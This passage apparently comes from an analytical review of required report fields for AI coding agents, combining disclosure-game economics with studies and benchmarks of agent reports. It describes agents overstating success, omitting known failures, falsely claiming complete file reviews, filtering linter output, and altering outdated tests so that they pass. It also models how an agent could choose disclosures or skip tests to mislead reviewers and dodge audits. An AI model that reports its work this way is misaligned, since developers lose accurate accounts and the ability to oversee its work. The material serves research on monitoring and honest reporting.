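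Limiting the choice can also hurt, which is why the qualifier "under certain circumstances" matters. Suppose the five checks are very demanding, so that good repairs pass each one with probability 0.3 and poor repairs with probability 0.05. A developer who names one check judges about 63 repairs in 100 correctly, because most good repairs fail it. If the agent may show any pass it has, he judges 80 correctly, because any pass is good evidence. So a team should name the check when nearly everything passes, as with ordinary unit tests, and can allow more freedom when passes are rare. The fixed order works in both cases because it shows the reader both whether the first check passed and whether any did.

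*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a sender who may show several pieces of evidence out of a larger number, with more than two grades for each. It measures informativeness by the correlation between the truth and the reader's guess. When the sender may show three pieces, the predicted correlation is 0.70 if she has only three, 0.85 if she has ten and 0.24 if she has fifty. With ten, a sender who can't produce three good pieces probably has a bad case, and the reader can infer this from what she shows. With fifty, almost any sender can find three good pieces, so showing them reveals little. As the amount of evidence grows further, the correlation falls to zero.

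A rule that the agent must list exactly three checks would therefore achieve little on a project with fifty. Senders in that position hardly ever show fewer than three anyway, so the rule only forces them to do what they already do. Farina and colleagues discuss three other rules:

- **Prescribe the items.** This removes the choice, but the effect can go either way, as in the example of the demanding checks.
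- **Require more items.** In their model this always helps the reader. In practice it may not, if he lacks the attention for them.
- **Require a compressed summary**, like the nutrition label on food. Any summary loses information, and someone must be able to verify it.

"41 of 42 pass" is a compressed summary in this sense. It can't hide the failure, but it doesn't mention refunds.

Requiring more items may not work until every item is required. Antic and Chakraborty model a sender who must truthfully reveal a minimum number of facts, and their method can be applied to a small case with three checks, where every combination of passes and failures is equally likely. The developer wants to merge if at least two checks pass, but the agent wants him to merge if at least one does. The agent must report two of the three results. It reports that the first check passed and the third failed both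 when only the first passed and when the first and second passed. The developer then has even odds that the second check passed, so merging is as good a choice as refusing. The agent can pair the other one-pass and two-pass cases in the same way.

The developer merges in seven of the eight possible cases, although he would want to merge in only four. In six of those seven the agent has admitted a failure, so the admission doesn't protect him. This assumes that he merges at even odds. If he required slightly better odds, the agent would have to give up a few of the cases. Only a report of all three results prevents this. No current agent is known to plan its reports this cleverly, but the case shows why requiring a set number of facts gives weak protection when the agent picks them.

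### Choosing not to look

Truthful reporting can discourage an agent from testing, depending on the reward for each entry. Suppose the reward, whether a developer's approval or a training score, is 1 for "passed", 0 for "failed" and 0.8 for "not run", and that 30 percent of repairs have the defect. If the agent reports truthfully, running the test earns an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, while not running it earns 0.8. The agent therefore skips the test and truthfully writes "not run".

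Without enforcement, the same agent would test, because it could enter "passed" after a pass and "not run" after a failure, which is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. A sceptical developer would eventually notice that this agent always tests and that its "not run" always means a failure, so he could infer every result from the report. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found this paradox in product markets, where a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a rule, buyers suspect that a silent seller tested the product and disliked the result, so he may as well test and disclose. Under a rule that sellers obey, buyers know that a silent seller never tested, so he can skip testing and still get the price of an average product.

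The developer can get the agent to test again by lowering the value of "not run". At 0.6, the agent tests, because testing is worth 0.7. If the developer set "not run" at 0.7, the true chance that an untested repair is sound, the agent would skip the test whenever running it took any effort. So he has to value untested work below its real worth. This is unfair to an agent that had no password for the provider's test server. A reason code of "no access" would excuse it, but an agent that gains from the excuse has no reason to ask for the password.

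Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers should have to disclose, because voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information. The 0.94 in the example shows why. An agent that can hide failures benefits from good results without suffering from bad ones, so testing looks more valuable to it than it is. Shavell also distinguished mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing for sale. This distinction matters a great deal for a coding agent, because a failing test often lets it repair the fault. If the agent can repair a third of the defects it finds and then report a pass, testing is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓, or 0.8, the same as not testing. If it can repair more than a third, it tests even though "not run" is still worth 0.8. The agent is therefore most tempted not to test for faults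 it can't fix, such as a wrong setting in the shop's account with the provider.

Shavell's result also depends on what the agent knows beforehand. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, a later analysis, finds that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome when owners know more than buyers about their property even before investigating it. Coding agents may well be in this position, since an agent knows which of its repairs were straightforward and which were guesswork. Suppose that half its repairs have a 0.1 chance of a defect and the other half a 0.5 chance, so the average is still 0.3. Testing is worth 0.9 for the first half and 0.5 for the second. If a "not run" entry is worth 0.8, the agent tests only the safer half. Every entry is true, yet half of the repairs marked "not run" are defective. Lowering the value of "not run" to 0.6 no longer gets the riskier repairs tested,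 because it would have to fall below 0.5.

A simpler fix is to have a script run the tests after every change, so that the agent doesn't decide whether to run them. The script can run only tests that exist and that it has the passwords for, so the developer still needs the "not verified" field for whatever those tests don't cover.

### How often a reviewer must check

Scoring "not run" correctly doesn't stop an agent from lying about it. For that, the agent must stand to lose something. Let *g* be what the agent gains from a false entry, compared with a true one, if nobody notices. Let *L* be what it loses, again compared with the truth, if the reviewer finds out. If the reviewer audits the entry with probability *a*, meaning that he compares it with an independent record and always recognises a false one, a false entry brings the agent (1 − *a*)*g* − *aL* on average. Truth pays at least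 as well when this is zero or less, which gives

*a* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

With a gain of 1, the reviewer needs the following audit rates:

| Loss if caught | Share of entries to audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent |
| 4 | 20 percent |
| 9 | 10 percent |
| 99 | 1 percent |

Dye's threshold for damages is the same condition in different terms, because a seller who gains 1 and must then pay 10 loses 9 overall.

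The gain from misreporting depends on how the reviewer values each entry. If the reviewer values "not run" at 0.8, an agent whose test failed gains 0.8 by writing "not run" and 1 by writing "passed", while an agent that never ran the test gains 0.2 by writing "passed". Lowering the value of "not run" to 0.6 encourages testing and reduces the gain from reporting a failed test as "not run", but it doubles the gain from claiming a pass for a test that never ran. If *L* is 9, an audit rate of 10 percent is enough for all of these cases, because the largest possible gain is 1.

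The formula assumes that an audit always recognises a false entry. If it does so only half the time, the reviewer must do twice as many audits. If it never does, no audit rate is high enough.

The agent should not be able to predict which entries the reviewer will audit. If a developer always reruns only the unit tests, the agent has no reason to be truthful about the integration test. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Mass (2024) analysed a reader who can run a limited test of her own, which the sender knows about before deciding what to disclose. A test without randomness would give her the most information directly, but the best test for her involves randomness because it also affects what the sender discloses. The reviewer can also choose what to audit after reading the report. Antic and Chakraborty describe an earlier model by Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) in which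 the receiver hears the sender's case and then picks one aspect to verify. A developer could read the payment report, notice that everything depends on the provider ignoring repeats, and check that.

Stricter enforcement can also reduce disclosure. The published version of Dye's paper (2017) reports that a seller discloses less often when either the damages or the chance of getting caught goes up. The result for damages probably doesn't carry over to agents, but an audit that catches a false entry before the merge does protect the developer, much as damages protect Dye's buyers. If the developer then treats "not run" more generously, agents gain more by hiding a failure there. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the risk of lawsuits for hiding bad news crowds out firms' disclosures of good news. In a work report, strict auditing of "failed" could make an empty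 field so reassuring that agents take less trouble over "checked".

*L* is harder to interpret for a trained model than for a seller, because the model owns nothing and usually won't remember the audit. During training, the loss can be a lower score. The developers check some share of the reports against the logs, give a lower score to any attempt with a false entry, and adjust the model towards the attempts that scored well. The audit rate is then the share of training reports they check, and the model doesn't need to know that audits exist. After release, a false entry leads to more than a returned report only if the vendor trains on such cases or the team changes its instructions or switches to another agent.

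Scores in training often have a floor, and this limits *L*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a pass earns 1 and a caught lie earns 0. If an honest report of failure also earns 0, the agent loses nothing by getting caught, and under the formula developers must audit every report. If an honest failure earns *h*, the gain from lying is 1 − *h* and the loss is *h*, so the required audit rate is 1 − *h*. An audit rate of 10 percent is enough only if an honest failure earns at least 0.9, almost as much as success, which gives the agent little reason to get the code right. Developers can avoid this problem by allowing negative scores for lies, or by having a program compare every entry with the log, so that *a* is close to 1.

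Such penalties teach a model to avoid false entries that the auditors find. They don't discourage an entry like "an existing issue in a related area", which is true, and may even push the model towards such entries.

### What an execution log can settle

The audit calculation applies only to verifiable answers, that is, answers that the reviewer could compare with the log or another independent record. Each of the four fields contains some of these:

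| Field | What the log can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | Whether each check ran, on which version, how many times and with what result | Whether the check was a good test of the requirement |
| Not verified | Whether a check marked "not run" really did not run | Whether the list is complete |
| Failed | Whether the list leaves out a check that failed in its last run | Faults that no check looked for |
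| Alternatives discarded | Which approaches the agent tried and undid | Which ones it only considered, and why it dropped any of them |

The "Checked" entry works best. If a file changed after the last test run, a program can see this from the times in the log and reject the entry without understanding the code. However, the agent chooses the commands, so it partly controls what the log contains. If it runs the tests in a way that prints only the last line of the output, the log will contain only that line. The auditor then has to rerun the tests, or the team has to fix the command.

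An auditor can also use the log to check most of what the agent reports under "failed", including the refund test in the payment case. The log can show that the failure was there before the repair only if the agent also ran the test on the old code. Otherwise, the auditor can run it if the old version is in the repository.

The log can't show whether the "not verified" list is complete, so a person or a second agent has to check that field in random audits, and even a careful auditor will often miss an omission. If an audit finds a missing doubt one time in five, the reviewer must audit half of all reports to catch as many as perfect audits of 10 percent would.

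A team that receives many reports can detect some kinds of selection without examining any single report closely. Farina and colleagues point out that proving selection takes either direct evidence, such as an audit of how the sender chose, or repeated observations that show a systematic bias. Suppose the developers run the test themselves on 40 repairs that the agent marked "not run". They should find about 12 defects if the agent's decision to skip the test has nothing to do with the defect, and about 21 if the agent enters all its failures as "not run", a difference too large to blame on chance. A high count doesn't show that the agent lied, because they would also find too many defects if it truthfully skipped the repairs it had doubts about. The developers can use the log to tell the two cases apart, because only the lying agent ran the test.

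A reviewer can't make such a count for "Alternatives discarded", because an idea the agent dropped without trying leaves nothing to rerun. The best they can do is give the same task to a second agent and see whether it proposes a serious alternative that the first report left out.

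## Observation: what agents' own work reports leave out or overstate

The models in the last two sections describe an agent that knows an unfavourable result and withholds it. Most studies of real reports instead examine agents that claim more than their work established. The difference matters for the four fields because an agent that saw the refund test fail has something to enter under "failed", while one that wrongly believes its repair works will honestly enter "none".

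### Claims that users disputed

Besides estimating how many reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues sorted such claims by type. For this they used SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They looked for places where a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They collected 395 of these claims and compared each with the commands, results and code on record. For 56 of them the records did not settle what had gone wrong. The other 339 fall into four categories:

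| Category | Claims | Share | Typical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent announces finished or working results that the records do not establish |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | A wrong number, action or check result |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | A guess presented as the cause, or a wrong rule about how a tool behaves |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A real result credited to the wrong file, feature or version |

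Some claims fall into two categories, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The study did not test required fields, but its published cases give a fair idea of which claims such fields would have exposed.

Overstated success takes three forms. In one, which covers 56 claims, the agent treats a limited result as proof that everything works. One of these claims is about the plugin for OpenCode, a coding agent. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds against a mock, then hung for the user. Two of the fields would have exposed this. "Checked" requires the conditions of each check, so the mock would have appeared there, and startup inside OpenCode would have belonged under "not verified". Yang and colleagues suggest nearly the same wording for a faithful report.

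In 110 claims, the agent says the task is complete when part of it is missing. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded to the wrong place, so the pull request (the proposed change that the user wanted updated) still lacked the work. The agent could have listed plenty of genuine checks, but none of them concerned the pull request. A "Not verified" field would have exposed the gap only if the agent had gone through the requirements one by one.

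In the remaining 71 claims, agents promised behaviour under a condition that their code does not handle. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested 100 results each time, so the change had no effect there. Strictly applied, "not verified" covers this, because no check supported the agent's claim about the page. Another task required the same indexes, which speed up lookups, on all new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete," but its code skipped tables that already had a certain kind of key. An honest agent would have left this requirement out of "not verified" because it had passing tests, and the completed fields would then have made a wrong claim look well supported.

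In one misreported observation, an agent ran a linter, which checks code for errors and style, filtered the output down to the line ending "No fixes applied", and reported "All clean." Under "checked", the agent would have had to give the command, including the filter, next to the remaining line. Yang and colleagues think that showing this line beside the claim would have revealed the problem. A reader who knows the linter might well notice, but others will probably take "No fixes applied" as good news. A field requiring the number of errors would have worked better, because the agent had filtered that number out and would have had to run the linter again to get it.

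Other errors in this category don't involve checks. An agent that added four items to a list of six reported that the list now had 14. None of the four fields covers how much work the agent did, so this error would have stayed in the free text.

The fields work well against some misattributed evidence, but not all. One agent pushed a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had run on the previous version, before the new one started. The "Checked" field accepts only checks of the final version, so the agent would have had to name the version, and a program could have caught the mismatch. In another case, the user wanted an error message displayed on a particular card in the interface. The agent edited a similar list on the settings page and described it as the card. A check of the settings page would have passed, and the entry would have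 looked correct.

Faulty explanations are the hardest errors to fit into the format. While an agent was investigating missing sound in an app, a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving the audio. The final report stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data". This claim belongs under "not verified", but an agent that treats a guess as fact is unlikely to list it there. "Alternatives discarded" covers rival approaches and rival readings of the request, and a team could extend it to rival causes for debugging work.

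All 339 claims are errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users notice a broken feature much sooner than a wrong explanation of why a feature works, so the sample probably overrepresents overstated success. Yang and colleagues accept that the selection may have altered the frequencies. The selection also excludes most omissions, because every case starts with a statement that the user disputed, and an agent that never mentions a failing test gives the user no statement to dispute.

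Sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, rising to nine messages and 32 minutes at the 90th percentile. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of the messages in these cases, compared with 18 percent in other sessions, although some of that dissatisfaction was surely about the broken software.

### How often reports go wrong

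Yang and colleagues based the 37 percent prevalence figure on a random sample of sessions, not on complaints. They drew 500 sessions, took one report from each session that had one, and kept the 435 reports that described work on a task. Of these, 162 contained at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. Omissions did not count as unfaithful claims, so the failing refund test would not count against the payment summary, which never mentions refunds.

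The 37 percent figure could be too low for these reports, because claims that the records couldn't settle did not count as unfaithful. It also may not apply to other settings, because the sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to log their work with a particular tool, and abandoned sessions may have left no log. The researchers present the figure as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for the whole collection.

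In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, then a second pass to discard poorly supported ones. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58 percent of the 16,118 remaining episodes. Only violated instructions (38.33 percent) and misread intentions (26.95 percent) were more common. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in a larger share of episodes for command-line agents (26.66 percent) than for agents built into a code editor (20.36 percent).

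Tang and colleagues also report that complaints became rarer overall while inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of them. The larger share doesn't mean agents misreport more often. If complaints fell from 100 to 60 per thousand sessions and complaints about reports fell from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20 to 25 percent. The rise also isn't statistically significant in some of their breakdowns. The trend does suggest that agents have improved faster at the work than at describing it.

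The two studies are not independent, because Yang and colleagues took their disputed claims from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and both datasets include SWE-chat. Tang and colleagues also count only misreports that drew an objection in the conversation, so they miss cases where the developer silently fixed the code or never found the error.

In benchmarks, researchers can check whether a task succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, did this for two sets of tasks and counted "false successes", where an agent says it completed a task but the state of the simulated environment shows otherwise. In tau2-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer. Where only the agent could change anything, 45 to 48 percent of the failures were false successes. In the telecom tasks, where the customer could also act, the figure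 was 3 percent, plausibly because a customer who can see that his phone still doesn't work won't accept that the problem is solved. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing code, Advani reports a rate of 75.8 percent among coding agents that assessed their own work and gave an explicit status.

A reviewer can't use these percentages directly, because most of them are shares of failures and the reviewer doesn't know which tasks failed. Suppose an agent fails 30 tasks in 100, claims success on 47 percent of those, and truthfully reports success on the other 70. About 14 of its 84 claims of success are false, so a developer who reads "done" has a one in six chance of being misled. If the agent failed only 5 tasks in 100 and still claimed success on 47 percent of them, the chance would be about one in 40.

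### Success claims that rest on passing tests

An agent can be wrong about its work because it never tested the work or because its tests missed the fault. A required "checked" field exposes untested work, but it helps much less when the tests missed the fault, which appears to be very common.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests on real software projects, each building on the code left by the earlier ones. Hidden tests based on the projects' own history graded every request. For one analysis, they sampled 300 submissions that failed the hidden tests and 300 that passed, from five models in an earlier version of the experiment. In 184 of the 300 failures (61.3 percent), the agent's last test run had passed and its closing message claimed success. The same was true of 49.7 percent of the submissions that passed the hidden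 tests, so this combination was, if anything, a little more common when the work was wrong. The researchers identified these cases with fixed text-matching rules, and an independent version of the rules gave 56.3 percent for the failures instead of 61.3.

A count of all 55,487 submissions by ten models in the main experiment gives a similar result. The agents ran tests before 97 percent of submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for all submissions. Some of these failures may be unfair to the agents, since a second model that re-ran doubtful cases attributed about one failure in six to the hidden test. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, only 52.7 percent of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests.

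Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents test what they wrote rather than what the user asked for. If so, an entry such as "All tests pass" gives the reviewer little information, even if it is true. More detail about which tests were run would help only somewhat. In about half of the 184 cases, the agent last ran its own script or a selection of tests, which a good entry would reveal. In the other half, it ran the project's whole test suite, and a reviewer would have had no reason to ask for more.

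The "failed" field would address fewer omissions, but it would catch them more often. In at least 43 of the 300 sampled failures, about one in seven, the agent's own test output named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and that test was still failing when it last appeared in the output. An agent filling in the field honestly would have listed that test. The true number is probably higher because agents often print only summary lines.

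Under the definitions in the payment example, the agent should also say whether each failure was there before its change. Agents rarely check this. *FeatureArc* examined 321 cases and found that the agent had run the same test on the starting code in only 23. Most agents that ended on a failing test dismissed it without this comparison. An entry like "It also fails on the old code" should therefore include the command that showed this.

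Cuadron and Gupta traced two cases in detail, chosen for clarity rather than at random, that bear on what the report's fields should contain. In the first, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators (markers that a programmer attaches to a function) to a Python library, and each worked on its own. The next request, in a new conversation, was to make them work together. The agent considered preserving the old behaviour, saw that the code was only one change old, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It gave accurate test counts and declared validation complete, but decorators used alone no longer worked. The "checked" field would have been accurate. The "alternatives discarded" field would have had to list keeping the old behaviour, and the developer needed to know that the agent had decided against it. This is the clearest example in these studies of why that field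 is useful.

In the other case, Claude Fable 5 only had to add one function to a library. It ran the test suite and found two old tests failing because an earlier request had changed the required output. The agent altered a second function to satisfy these outdated tests, which undid the earlier work, and correctly reported that all 87 tests passed. The "failed" field would have omitted the two failures because the agent had made those tests pass, and none of the four fields covers changes outside the request. A team could fix this by requiring agents to list such changes, which a program could compare with the files the agent edited.

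### Admissions and completion claims

In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted a shortfall. If both kinds of report were equally likely to be contradicted, all nine contradictions would fall among the 40 about 1.6 percent of the time. However, the result is still compatible with a true contradiction rate of up to about 13 percent for reports that admit a shortfall, and the same five models wrote all the reports, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

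Admissions of failure are usually accurate, which makes sense because an agent gains little by inventing a failure. But *AgentSWE* counted only contradictions, so a report that admitted one failure and left out three others would have passed. A reviewer can therefore usually believe an entry under "failed" but can't assume the list is complete. The admissions in *AgentSWE* were also voluntary. An agent that must fill in "not verified" every time, and learns that reviewers are lenient about "not run", has a reason to make admissions it would not otherwise make.

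In some of the contradicted reports, the agent clearly had the relevant facts. Qwen3.6 reported that a web-research agent it had built was complete and validated, and that every citation led to its source. One round earlier, the benchmark's feedback had scored both test cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash tuned an agent on practice tasks and wrote in its notes that four of them had got worse, one falling from 97 to 0 and another from 99 to 5. The benchmark delivered that version, and the final report did not mention the four regressions. If the report format had required a "failed" field and defined a drop in score as a failure, an honest report would probably have listed them.

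The agents that these agents built sometimes misreported their work too. In 13 of the 33 runs that extended an existing product and delivered a result, the product reported outcomes at run time that its own records contradicted. One described a change to a workspace as applied exactly once, when the record showed it had never been applied.

### What reports leave out

Few of these studies count omissions, which are harder to measure because someone has to decide what the report should have contained. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) avoids that judgement by counting all of the agent's actions. Across 5,115 sessions, it finds that reports mentioned an average of 9.4 percent of them. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

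This figure is a poor measure of how much developers are missing, because it gives an unmentioned failing test the same weight as an unmentioned directory listing. Most of the omitted actions were probably steps like opening a file, and including them all would make the report as long as the log. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, after adjusting for the length of the session and the report. That difference is detectable across thousands of sessions but too small to help judge a single report.

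*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measures omissions in a way that is closer to what a reviewer would ask. It poses questions about the state of a task at successive points in the work, then compares how well the report and the execution record answer them. If the record contains an answer that the report does not, the report has a gap. The result depends on the choice of questions, but leaving out a directory listing no longer counts as a gap.

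In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a version of GPT-5.6 audited the security of 100 files but never opened 25 of them, mostly in one layer of the application. Its report listed at length the areas it had covered. The evaluators classed this as an omission rather than a false claim because the agent never wrote that it had read every file. A "checked" entry with both totals, "75 of 100 files opened", would have exposed the gap. It would not have shown that the agent also missed two of the four defects the researchers had planted, because the agent had read all four of the files containing them in full.

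In a second task, a check before a software release, the same model opened 136 of 221 files. One of the 85 it skipped contained a planted defect. The evaluators point out that compiling the code does not show an agent what the files contain. An agent could therefore truthfully enter "All modules compile" under "checked" for files it had never read, so the field would need to distinguish compiling a file from reviewing it.

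*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, includes a case that fits the definition of omission. The agent found a defect in the code but did not change the file. Three visible tests still passed, and the agent reported the status as current with all tests passing. The evaluators faulted the report for leaving out the known defect, not for the later failure of hidden tests, which the agent could not have known about. The scenario was designed to induce deception, so it does not show how often this happens in ordinary work. It does show that a report can give accurate test results and still omit something the agent knew. Under the required format, the unfinished change would have belonged under "not verified", because no test in "checked" supported it.

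Comparing a report with the log can also reveal actions that the user would have wanted to hear about. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran 14 combinations of model and software through six small coding scenarios, three times each. He checked each final message against the agent's command log for claims that tests pass when the agent ran none, destructive commands that the message never mentions, and file edits with almost no explanation. Google's Gemini CLI did at least one of these in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the other combinations never did. The counts combine the three behaviours, so they don't show how many destructive commands went unmentioned. With only three runs per scenario, they are too small to rank the products.

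The proposed format would also fail to expose an unmentioned destructive command. Deleting a folder is neither a check nor a failure, and there is no discarded alternative to report if the agent never considered another way of doing the job. A program that searches the log for such commands would be more reliable than a fifth field, at least for the commands it recognises.

Parikh also tested what agents do when a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Codex complied without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, and Claude Code in none of six. The software around the model also affected the result. Gemini 3.5 Flash complied without comment in half of its six replies in Gemini CLI and in every reply in OpenCode. An agent that had read the documentation was omitting something, and should have listed the interpretation of the task it dropped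 under "alternatives discarded", but one that had not read it could truthfully have left that field empty.

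## Experiments with models that fill in reports

The agents in the observational studies wrote their reports without a required format, so those studies can suggest what a required field would have caught but can't test whether it would have. A test has to keep the work the same and change only the report. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* includes such an experiment, comparing free-form and fixed-schema summaries of the same agent runs.

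### Free summaries and a fixed schema

In this study, an agent repaired bugs in Python projects in four stages: it investigated, wrote a fix, ran tests and assessed the remaining risk. After each stage, a model used only the agent's reports to answer questions about the state of the work, such as which test scripts the agent had created. Each answer earned full, half or no credit. Across 37 tasks, the model earned 52 percent of the credit, compared with 93 percent when it had the full record.

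The researchers compared formats on 30 held-out tasks by adding a new summary to the agent's existing reports. One version summarised progress, and another followed a fixed schema. A third, the targeted version, focused on the kinds of information that reports on other tasks had lost most often: failures, facts, progress and the state of the environment. The middle column of the table covers only facts that the original reports omitted and that a reader could not infer from them.

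| Summary added to the reports | Credit on omitted facts | Credit on all questions | Length, free summary = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 51.2% | – |
| Free | 3.1% | 51.8% | 1 |
| Fixed schema | 28.1% | 59.7% | 2.0 |
| Targeted | 60.2% | 68.6% | 3.6 |
| Targeted, held to the free summary's length | 11.0% | 56.4% | 0.9 |

The fixed schema recovered about nine times as much of the omitted information as the free summary, but still missed more than 70 percent of it. The schema was also twice as long, and length matters, because the targeted summary's recovery fell from 60 to 11 percent when the researchers held it to the free summary's length. They did not test the schema at that length, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from the fields.

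Another test suggests that the list of topics matters less when the writer has plenty of space. A model with the full record rewrote the agent's reports at roughly their original length. The rewrites earned 75.5 percent of the credit without the list and 75.7 percent with it, compared with 67.2 percent for the originals. A writer with the full record and enough space probably covers most of the listed topics anyway. If so, a schema would help most with short reports, which are the kind a busy developer reads.

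Two of the four proposed fields ask about failures and rejected options, the information that the reports conveyed worst. When the researchers put their questions directly to the agents, the agents scored 82 points higher on failures than a reader of their reports did, 64 points higher on rejected options, and about 29 points higher on risks. Adding a free-form summary still left gaps of 81 points for failures and 64 for rejected options.

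The study also included 99 cases where a report mentioned something without enough detail. Adding another mention did not improve the reader's score in these cases, but adding evidence from the record raised it by 19 points. The researchers could see the correct answers when they picked the evidence, and some of it nearly repeated them. The gain was 14 points without the 11 cases where the evidence was most similar to the answers. An entry like "Tested against a fake provider" may therefore be little better than no entry unless it gives the test and its result.

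All the readers in these experiments were models, and the scores measure only what they could recover. If the schema had prompted the writer to invent entries, the scores would have fallen only where an invented entry led to a wrong answer. The writer also had nothing to lose by admitting a failure.

### When the agent has nothing to enter

The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a case in which required sections led to invented content. An AI team at the phone maker Oppo analysed about 1,000 reports by "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long documents. The team sorted the errors into 14 types, and nearly 20 percent of all errors were plausible but invented content. When a system could not access a database it had planned to use, it kept the plan and filled the blank sections with made-up material. One system gave an investment fund's annual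 return over 20 years as exactly 30.2 percent, though no such figure is public. Another presented 24 references as verified, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of the original research.

The 20 percent is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how many reports contained inventions. The systems, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, are also well behind current ones. The team did not compare these reports with reports in which the systems could mark a section as unavailable, though it concluded that such systems need transparent ways to admit what they don't know. In a work report, a reason code such as "no access" would serve that purpose, because it lets the agent make a true entry with no more effort than a false one.

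However, an agent that can admit a gap may still not do so. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* asked twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review, which amounts to one required entry. The evaluators counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In its report, the agent admitted this in 20 percent of those runs, did not mention it in 27 percent, and falsely claimed a complete review in 53 percent.

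Models differed greatly in how they reported incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 did not mention the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs and claimed full coverage in 8. Claude Opus 5 always addressed its coverage, but did so falsely in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. A form that required a statement about coverage would therefore change Grok's reports much more than Claude's.

If a form had forced an entry in all 213 silent runs, and those entries had split between admissions and false claims in the same proportion as in the other incomplete runs, admissions would have risen from 20 to 27 percent and false claims from 53 to 73 percent. A direct demand, such as "list the files you did not open", might work better than a general question about scope. Even if it didn't, a program could catch the false claims by comparing them with the log. Fixed fields alone don't prevent false entries. As Yang and colleagues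 note, Advani's study of false success identified some of its cases from structured status fields.

Some false entries originate in the text that an agent's tools return. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested agents with tool output whose wording was either misleading or clear. With misleading wording, agents overclaimed in 62 to 100 percent of answers, depending on the type of claim. Clear wording reduced overclaims about scope to 8 percent, about completeness to zero and about uncertainty to 20 percent, but overclaims about where an identifier came from stayed at 94 percent. When one estimate implied another, agents sometimes reported the second as definite. A team that adds a "checked" field should therefore also make its test tools print how many tests exist and how many ran, because an agent that never sees the total can't report it.

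### Confidence entries

A report format could also ask the agent how confident it is in each claim. This would take little extra work, and a reviewer could then focus on the claims the agent is less sure of. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) tested whether models' stated confidence is reliable enough for this. They asked models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) factual questions and had each model state its confidence in its answer.

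Their measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen fabricated one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. Mason and Anand found values between 0.28 and 0.36, so in roughly two pairs out of three the model was more confident in the fabrication. A reviewer who checked the least confident claims first would have done worse at finding fabrications than one who picked at random.

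This result depends heavily on the questions. Some covered common knowledge or true but implausible facts (wombats produce cube-shaped droppings), and some were unanswerable. Confidence was highest on questions about invented things that sound real, such as a made-up syndrome, so a test with fewer of these might give a less alarming figure. The models were also answering from memory, whereas a coding agent that reports "41 of 42 pass" usually has the test output in its context. The finding is probably most relevant to report entries that no output supports, such as "The provider ignores the repeat".

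Mason and Anand looked for better signals. Fabricated answers tended to be longer, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.63. No combination of text features exceeded 0.70. The entropy of each token, which measures how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the possible next words, gave an AUC of 0.757. But the pattern reversed for citations, where the models generated fabricated ones with more certainty than real ones. A reviewer can't see entropy in a written report, so the software around the agent would have to record it.

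### Questions asked afterwards

A reviewer could question the agent once the work is done instead of requiring an entry in the report. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, the researchers copied the agent's session at each stage and questioned the copy, which answered from its context without using tools. The copies earned 94 percent of the credit, so the agents could have reported much more than they did.

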